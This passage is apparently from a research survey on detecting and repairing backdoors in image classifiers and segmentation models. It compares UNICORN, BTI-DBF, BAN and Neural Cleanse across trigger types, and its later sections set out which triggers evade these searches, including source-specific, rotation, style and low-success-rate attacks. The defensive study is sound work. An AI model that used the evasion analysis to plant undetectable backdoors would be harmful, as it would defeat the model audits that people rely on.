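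A backdoor should make the shift for its target label unusually small. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the target label's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average for all labels, while the smallest shift in a clean model was 1.48 below. The cut-off was 2.0 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but 3.5 for a 200-class dataset, so a defender has to set it for each task.

The repair then minimises ℒ(f(x), y) + β·ℒ(g(h(x) + s), y), which trains the final layer to give the correct label even after the shift. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate of the injected triggers fell from 99.71% to 2.43%, and accuracy fell from 93.73% to 92.24%. The success rate ended below 1% for the warp and IAD, and was highest for the BadNets patch, at 10.88%.

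Iwahana and colleagues did not compare their method with BTI-DBF. Reconstructing the trigger's effect was also not clearly necessary. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that looks for neither a trigger nor backdoor neurons, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an average attack success rate of 2.02% and higher accuracy. But on traffic signs, attacks still succeeded 34.09% of the time on average after FT-SAM, compared with 2.39% for the reconstructed shift. The tests measured only the injected triggers, so they don't show whether other triggers still worked.

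Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, correct the model's predictions and leave its weights alone. Their method is for segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture, and for backdoors that relabel one class as another, such as cars as road. They describe the attack as moving an amount of probability ξ from the victim class v to the target class t:

q = p + ξ(eₜ − e_v)

where p holds a pixel's probabilities without the trigger, q holds them with it, and e_v and eₜ pick out the two classes. If a trigger moves 0.6 from "car" to "road", a pixel with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 ends up with 0.2 and 0.7. Moving the 0.6 back would undo the attack, but the defender knows neither ξ nor the two classes.

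RePAIR infers the two classes from a pool of unlabelled pictures, some of which may carry the trigger. It looks for pixels that the model labels as road although their internal features still resemble a car's. It then shifts those features towards those of reference cars and, if needed, adjusts the final scores for the two classes. On street scenes, eight attacks had succeeded on 61% to 97% of the victim pixels in one network, and RePAIR reduced this to 0.46% to 7.86%. Segment Cleanse, which adapts Neural Cleanse to segmentation and, unlike RePAIR, reconstructs a trigger, left 0.36% to 96.85%. RePAIR was weaker on a second set of photographs, where it left 5.41% to 19.67%.

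Brosch and Maag did not test image classifiers. RePAIR depends on traces of the original class surviving in the model after the trigger changes its answer. UNICORN's disentanglement loss rests on a similar assumption, that the trigger's features override the ordinary ones without erasing them. If that is true of classifiers, a similar correction might work for them too.

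## Which kinds of trigger the search misses

UNICORN's average success rate of 95.60%, repeated in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, covers eight attacks. All eight send every image to one target label, and none creates a new pattern for each image. UNICORN did much worse on some other triggers, and on some of these eight when other researchers tested it.

The teams that developed BTI-DBF and BAN, two competing methods, report UNICORN's results by type of trigger. For each attack, the BTI-DBF team trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target labels, ran UNICORN five times on each, and counted how many of the 50 runs identified the right target label. The BAN team counted how many of 20 models UNICORN flagged as backdoored, whichever label caused the flag. The first three columns of figures come from the BTI-DBF experiments and the last three from BAN's.

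| Trigger | Right label, CIFAR-10 | Right label, traffic signs | Right label, ImageNet | Flagged of 20, ResNet18 | Flagged of 20, VGG16 | Flagged of 20, DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 100% | 92% | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| LC patch | 100% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Blend | 96% | 92% | 96% | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| WaNet | 86% | 34% | 28% | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| IAD | 18% | 32% | 32% | 11 | 17 | 16 |
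| BppAttack | 34% | 18% | 42% | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| SSDT (one source class) | – | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| No backdoor | – | – | – | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Random guessing would find the right label 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 2.3% on the 43 traffic signs and 1% on the 100 ImageNet classes. BAN's counts are all for CIFAR-10. The BTI-DBF experiments used UNICORN's default settings, while BAN's used stricter bounds.

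### Triggers that differ for every image

IAD generates a separate pattern for each image and applies it through a preset mask, whereas UNICORN looks for one pattern t that works on every image after a learned transformation.

UNICORN's formula can still express the attack, because P and Q can change each image differently. Nguyen and Tran's generator is an encoder-decoder, the same broad type of network as a UNet. The difficulty is more likely that the search has to learn which pattern belongs to which image from 100 clean images. A pattern made for a different image rarely works, because the attacker trained the model to ignore it. GRASP, a study summarised in the TrojAI report, found that the output of backdoored models often changes slowly around inputs with a trigger, which helps gradient searches find the trigger. For IAD, this region of slow change may be smaller and so harder to find,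 though neither team measured this.

On CIFAR-10, UNICORN identified the right label in 9 of 50 runs (18%). If the runs were independent, guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The runs covered only ten models, so they were not independent, and the evidence that UNICORN beats guessing is weaker than that figure suggests. The older methods did about as badly, at 16% to 24%.

BAN reports much higher counts for the same attack, with UNICORN flagging 11, 17 and 16 of 20 models. However, a model counts as flagged if the search succeeds for any label, even the wrong one. UNICORN also flagged 6, 6 and 8 of the clean models, which have no backdoor, so some of the flags on IAD models must come from accidental triggers.

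A rough correction is possible if accidental triggers are as common in backdoored models as in clean ones and occur independently of the backdoor. If UNICORN flags a share q of clean models and a share a of backdoored ones, the share it flags because of the backdoor is

(a − q) / (1 − q)

For IAD, this gives 36% on ResNet18, 79% on VGG16 and 67% on DenseNet121. The BTI-DBF experiments used ResNet18, so the 36% is the figure to compare with the 18%. It is also the least certain of the three, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 11 against 6 about one time in five. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger gaps on the other two architectures, so UNICORN did respond to the backdoor there.

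The two measures can also give different results for the same model. For example, the trigger for the true target might work on 95% of images while an accidental trigger for another label works on 97%. UNICORN would flag the model, which BAN's test counts as a success, but a method that selects the label with the strongest trigger would select the wrong one.

On traffic signs and ImageNet, UNICORN found the right label for IAD in 32% of runs, far above guessing, but it may not have recovered the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which cannot represent an input-aware trigger, scored 22% and 18% on the same two datasets. Training on poisoned images can make the target label easier to reach in general, an assumption behind the K-arm pre-screening, so a search can find the right label without recovering the trigger.

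BTI-DBF handles IAD much better than UNICORN does. It found the right label in every run on all three datasets, and also on a VGG16, a DenseNet121 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. BAN's tests partly confirm this. In them, the original BTI-DBF flagged 19 of 20 IAD models on ResNet18 and no clean ones, while BAN flagged 59 of 60 IAD models across three architectures. A defender who suspects an input-aware trigger has good reason to choose BTI-DBF or BAN over UNICORN if enough clean images are available. BAN used 500 and BTI-DBF used 2,500, while UNICORN's default is 100.

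### Warps

UNICORN finds warping triggers well on CIFAR-10 but much less reliably on traffic signs and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it identified the right label in 86% of runs, while no older method exceeded 28%, and it flagged 55 of BAN's 60 WaNet models. Its identification rate dropped to 34% on traffic signs and 28% on ImageNet.

The ImageNet result seems to conflict with the success rates reported by Wang and colleagues, who developed UNICORN, but they could both be right. Wang and colleagues report that the triggers UNICORN recovered for WaNet succeeded on 99.74% of images for an ImageNet ResNet18, 99.85% for a VGG16 and 94.62% for a DenseNet169. These rates are only for the true target label. If the triggers for several other labels worked nearly as well, the true label would not stand out. This is plausible because the default settings produced working triggers for every model in BAN's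 experiments, including clean ones.

The number of labels could account for much of the drop. Suppose each wrong label has the same chance r of beating the true one, independently of the others. In a model with K labels, the search then names the right one with probability

(1 − r)^(K − 1)

The 86% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an r of about 1.7%. With that r, the search would find the right label 49% of the time with 43 labels and 19% of the time with 100. The measured figures are not far from these, at 34% and 28%. The calculation works less well for blends. It predicts a fall from 96% to 64% on ImageNet, but UNICORN stayed at 96%. A blend seems to give the true label a large enough lead that adding more labels doesn't change the result.

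Other differences between the datasets explain less. The traffic signs and the CIFAR-10 pictures were both 32 × 32 pixels, and all the models were ResNet18s, so neither image size nor architecture can explain the drop from 86% to 34%. The defender also had a similar number of clean images, about 2,000 and 2,500. The default thresholds are a more likely factor. Wang and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the same SSIM limit may allow different changes to a traffic sign, which has flat colours and sharp outlines. A defender can check this by repeating the calibration on clean models for each dataset.

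Switching to BTI-DBF may not solve the problem. The BTI-DBF paper reports that the method found the right target label for WaNet in every run on all three datasets. But in BAN's tests, the original version flagged only 7 of 20 WaNet models on CIFAR-10, 4 of 10 on Tiny-ImageNet and 6 of 10 on 200 ImageNet classes. The repaired version, which penalizes the feature mask, flagged 18, 6 and 9, while BAN flagged all 40.

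### Reduced colour depth

In the UNICORN paper's tests across four spaces, the average success rate was lowest for BppAttack, at 93.92%, though still high. In the BTI-DBF experiments on three datasets, UNICORN found the right label in 34%, 18% and 42% of runs. The number of labels cannot explain this pattern, because the best result came from the dataset with the most labels.

In BAN's tests, the number of models UNICORN flagged depended heavily on the architecture. It flagged 17 of 20 BppAttack models on ResNet18 but only 8 of 20 on DenseNet121. It also flagged 8 clean DenseNet121 models, so the test gives no sign that it detected the backdoor on that architecture. Wang and colleagues had recovered a trigger with a 96.74% success rate from a DenseNet121 with the same kind of backdoor. BAN's stricter bounds could explain the difference if they excluded triggers that the search would have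 found under the default bounds. The models also came from different training runs.

The sensitivity tests do not support another possible explanation, that the trigger is too faint for P and Q to reproduce. The reconstruction threshold may allow errors larger than BppAttack's rounding, and Q could then blur away the exact values the backdoor responds to. But when Wang and colleagues halved the threshold to 0.005, feature similarity for BppAttack fell from 0.69 to 0.67, so a more accurate reconstruction did not help.

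A defender can check for BppAttack without the search, because its rounding and dithering contain no secret pattern. The defender can apply them directly to clean images, at each depth from 1 to 7 bits, and see whether the predictions shift to one label. Testing 100 images at all seven depths, with and without dithering, takes 1,400 classifications. The defender should also test a clean model of the same architecture, because coarse rounding damages images and causes errors even without a backdoor. An attacker could evade this check by using a different dithering method. In that case BAN, which flagged 58 of 60 BppAttack models, is the better option.

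### Simple patches

UNICORN's formula includes every trigger that Neural Cleanse can describe, yet it flagged fewer patch backdoors in BAN's tests:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | Total | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 56 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| UNICORN | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 49 of 60 | 20 of 60 |

A gap of seven models in 60 could barely be explained by chance. But UNICORN also flagged a third of the clean models, so some of its 49 flags are probably due to accidental triggers, which would make its real disadvantage larger than the difference in totals.

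Xu and colleagues, who developed BAN, think that a patch leaves weak traces in a model's features. Newer methods add penalties to their searches to handle powerful attacks, but these penalties favour strong features, so the searches pass over weak ones. To measure the strength of the traces, Xu and colleagues used BAN's mask to split the features into a benign part and a backdoor part, then measured the model's loss when it classified pictures from the backdoor part alone. The loss was 2.80 for BppAttack, 2.34 for WaNet and 2.25 for IAD, but only 0.26 for the BadNets patch and 0.20 for the blend. A loss of 0.26 corresponds to a probability of 77% for the correct label, so the patch model still classified most pictures correctly from its supposed backdoor features.

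This explanation fits the original BTI-DBF, which missed most patches and all blends, but it fits UNICORN less well. UNICORN flagged 55 of 60 blends, even though blends had the weakest features by this measure. It flagged only 40 of 60 for BppAttack, which had the strongest features, and that was its lowest count in BAN's main test.

The stricter bounds may also explain the missed patches. With default settings, UNICORN identified the right label for a patch in every run on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and its developers flagged 19 of 20 patch models. If BAN's tighter "mask size" limits the image mask, it is the setting at which UNICORN recovered patches least faithfully in its developers' tests. The misses would then result from bounds tightened to reduce false alarms, rather than from a general weakness of the method.

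The share of poisoned training data also affects how strong a patch's features are. In BAN's experiments, the loss on the backdoor features was 0.17 when 1% of the training images carried the patch, 0.35 at 5%, 2.06 at 10% and 2.43 at 20%, even though the attack success rate was above 98% at every share. BAN and UNICORN both use patch models trained with 5% of the images poisoned, and neither paper tests UNICORN on models with a different share. If weak features do matter, UNICORN would miss more backdoors at 1% than these tests suggest.

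Simple triggers can also be harder to recover from larger images. In the developers' own experiments on an ImageNet DenseNet169, UNICORN's recovered triggers scored 92.45% for the patch, 87.75% for the blend and 85.50% for the SIG stripes. The last two would fail the 90% rule.

The obvious remedy is to run Neural Cleanse as well. It flagged 115 of BAN's 120 patch and blend models, compared with 104 for UNICORN, and none of the clean ones. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, so running both takes a little over a third more computing time than running UNICORN alone.

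### Backdoors that depend on the source class

A source-specific backdoor works only on images of certain classes. For example, a trigger might make a model classify cars as planes but have no effect on frogs. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger works on every class but gives each a different target label, usually the next one in the list. The model then classifies class 1 as class 2, and so on, with the last class classified as the first.

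UNICORN assumes that one trigger sends images of all classes to one label, and Wang and colleagues tested only backdoors of that kind. If a backdoor in a ten-class model has one source class, then even if the search found the attacker's exact trigger, it would work on only one of the nine non-target classes, and its measured success rate would be 11%. With 200 classes, the rate would be 0.5%. An all-to-all trigger gives the same rates for every label, because each label receives images from only one other class. These rates are all far below the 90% threshold.

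An all-to-all trigger is also hard to notice in the overall predictions. If a test set has ten classes of equal size, an accurate model assigns each label to 10% of the images. The trigger only exchanges the labels, so each is still assigned to 10% of the images.

The search would not settle on the attacker's trigger in any case, because its loss averages over all the images. In the car example, suppose the attacker's trigger gives "plane" a probability of almost 100% on cars and 1% on the other eight classes. The average cross-entropy loss is then about 4.1. A general trigger that gives "plane" a probability of 30% on every image has a loss of only 1.2. Gradient descent will therefore move from the attacker's trigger towards the general one.

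The disentanglement loss adds to the problem. It combines the features that the trigger activates with the remaining features of a different clean image, and it is low only if the model still gives the target label. If a source-specific backdoor works only on cars, the model needs to detect both the trigger and a car, so the loss is high even for the true trigger when the other image is a frog.

BAN's developers tested one such attack, SSDT, which combines a single source class with triggers that differ between images. They also tested Adap-Blend, an attack that other researchers designed to evade detectors and that has one target label. These are the numbers of models flagged, out of 20:

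| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 18 | 15 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| SSDT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

UNICORN flagged every Adap-Blend model but failed on SSDT. Xu and colleagues write that their method resists both attacks "while other methods fail", which is true of UNICORN only for SSDT.

SSDT triggers vary between images and SSDT uses a single source class, and either difference from the standard attacks could explain why UNICORN failed. The single source class is the more likely cause, because IAD triggers also vary between images and UNICORN still flagged 11 of 20 IAD models on the same architecture.

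Zero flags is still surprisingly low. UNICORN flagged 6 of 20 clean ResNet18 models, and at that rate it should have flagged about six SSDT models by accident. The probability of flagging none would be less than one in a thousand. Xu and colleagues do not discuss this, but SSDT's training may make accidental triggers rarer, or the bounds may have differed between the two experiments.

To catch source-specific backdoors, a defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately. A model with K classes has K(K − 1) ordered pairs, because each class can be the source for each of the others:

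| Number of classes | Searches by label | Searches by pair | Time by pair, at 120 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 3 hours |
| 200 | 200 | 39,800 | 55 days |

The times are extrapolations for one graphics card and 32 × 32 images. Pairs also cover backdoors with several source classes, because a trigger that works on three source classes will work for three pairs. An all-to-all backdoor in a ten-class model should work for ten pairs.

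Each of these searches would use only images of the source class, both for stamping and for the features that the disentanglement loss mixes in. With the default of ten images per class, each search would train two UNets on ten images and would probably overfit. Wang and colleagues did not try these searches.

More searches also mean more false alarms. If searching ten labels gives a 5% false-alarm rate, and each search is independent and equally likely to go wrong, searching 90 pairs gives a 37% rate. The real rate could be higher, since turning cats into dogs takes a smaller change than turning every class into dogs. The threshold would have to be set using pair searches on clean models.

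*Isolate Trigger* describes a way to find suspicious pairs without testing every target. Its first stage trains a generator to move each clean image out of its own class, then records the class it ends up in. The method counts these moves in a table of source and target classes, and for each source a clustering algorithm separates targets with many moves from those with few. If most car images end up in "plane", that pair is flagged as suspicious. Clean models have favoured pairs too, which *Isolate Trigger* counts as natural backdoors worth repairing, so a suspicious pair is not evidence of an attack. A defender could still use the table to choose a few pairs for a UNICORN search.

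Repairing a model can be easier than detecting an all-to-all backdoor, because retraining on stamped images uses their correct labels and doesn't require a target. In the BTI-DBF paper's tests on CIFAR-10 models, retraining cut the success rates of five all-to-all backdoors from 65–92% to at most 2.81%.

A repair that assumes one target label can fail on all-to-all backdoors. BAN's developers ran FeatureRE, UNICORN's predecessor, on three such backdoors with the first class as its target. The average attack success rate was 89.05% before the repair and 89.01% after it. Fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced it to 7.78%. The researchers did not run UNICORN on these models, but its search also assumes one target label.

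### Rotations, flips, objects and strong changes of style

The eight attacks in the UNICORN paper don't include a rotation, flip, added object or strong change of style, and neither do the attacks in the BTI-DBF and BAN experiments. UNICORN's limits suggest how well it would find such triggers.

The SSIM limit is the main obstacle. Within each small window, apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero, SSIM is

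SSIM = [ 2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²) ] · [ 2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²) ]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness of the window in the original and the altered image, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, and σₓᵧ is the covariance, which measures whether the same positions are light or dark in both. A geometric trigger keeps the picture's content but moves it, so the covariance drops. A window that runs from dark to light in the original and from light to dark after a flip, with the same average, scores about −1.

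Rotating a 32 × 32 image by 10 degrees shifts the midpoint of each edge by almost three pixels, enough to put background where an outline used to be. The search would reject a rotation trigger if its average SSIM fell below 0.85. A flip has an additional problem, because networks that are exact inverses of each other cannot represent it with mask values between 0 and 1.

The mask limit matters less, even though a rotation changes nearly every pixel, because the mask applies to the learned representation, where changing a few values can alter the whole picture. Loosening the mask limit alone would not help much.

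Changes of style can break the SSIM limit without moving anything. Suppose a filter multiplies every pixel's brightness by k. Each of the two factors in the formula is then 2k/(1 + k²), so

SSIM = [ 2k / (1 + k²) ]²

Halving the brightness gives a score of 0.64, well below the limit of 0.85, although a person could still easily recognise the picture. The score stays above the limit only if k is at least about 0.66, a darkening of no more than a third. The three Instagram filters tested evidently left enough of the original for UNICORN to find working triggers, but a filter that turns day into night might change the picture too much.

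Added objects are a milder case because the SSIM limit leaves room for a fairly large sticker or pair of glasses. In a 224 × 224 picture, a square object 76 pixels wide covers about 12% of the image. Even if every 11 × 11 window that it touches scored 0, the average SSIM would still be about 0.85. Position is more of a problem, because a real sticker appears at a different place, size and angle in each photograph, unlike a digital patch, which always occupies the same pixels. P and Q would have to learn where to put the sticker in each image, as with an input-aware trigger.

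A defender can test for rotations and flips without a search. Rotating clean images in steps of 10 degrees, with and without a flip, gives 71 altered versions of each image, so testing 100 images takes 7,100 classifications. If the suspect model gives most images the same label at a certain angle and a clean model doesn't, the suspect model probably has a rotation backdoor. Sorting the same results by original class would also reveal an all-to-all rotation backdoor.

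Strong style changes take too many forms for such a list. A second search with a lower SSIM limit could find some of them, but it would also let in more accidental triggers, so it would need its own threshold from clean models. SSIM could also be replaced with a measure that compares what two pictures show instead of matching them position by position. This would allow rotations too, but the new search would have to be tested from scratch.

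### Attacks designed to evade inversion

Some attackers design backdoors specifically to defeat trigger inversion. UNICORN flagged all 20 models backdoored with one such attack, Adap-Blend, but none of the 20 backdoored with another, SSDT. BTI-DBF's developers tested their repair against Adap-Blended, a version of Adap-Blend, and against an attack they built to target BTI-DBF itself. After retraining, the two attacks succeeded on 1.85% and 0.78% of images, respectively. These figures are less reassuring than an outside test would be, because developers may not find the strongest attack against their own defence.

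A newer attack is deliberately less reliable so that it is harder to detect. According to *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), Neural Cleanse cannot distinguish models with low-success-rate backdoors from clean models, although it easily finds the same kind of backdoor when the success rate is high. The study also tested three other defences, but not UNICORN.

UNICORN's 90% rule could miss such backdoors too, unless the recovered trigger works much more often than the attacker's own.
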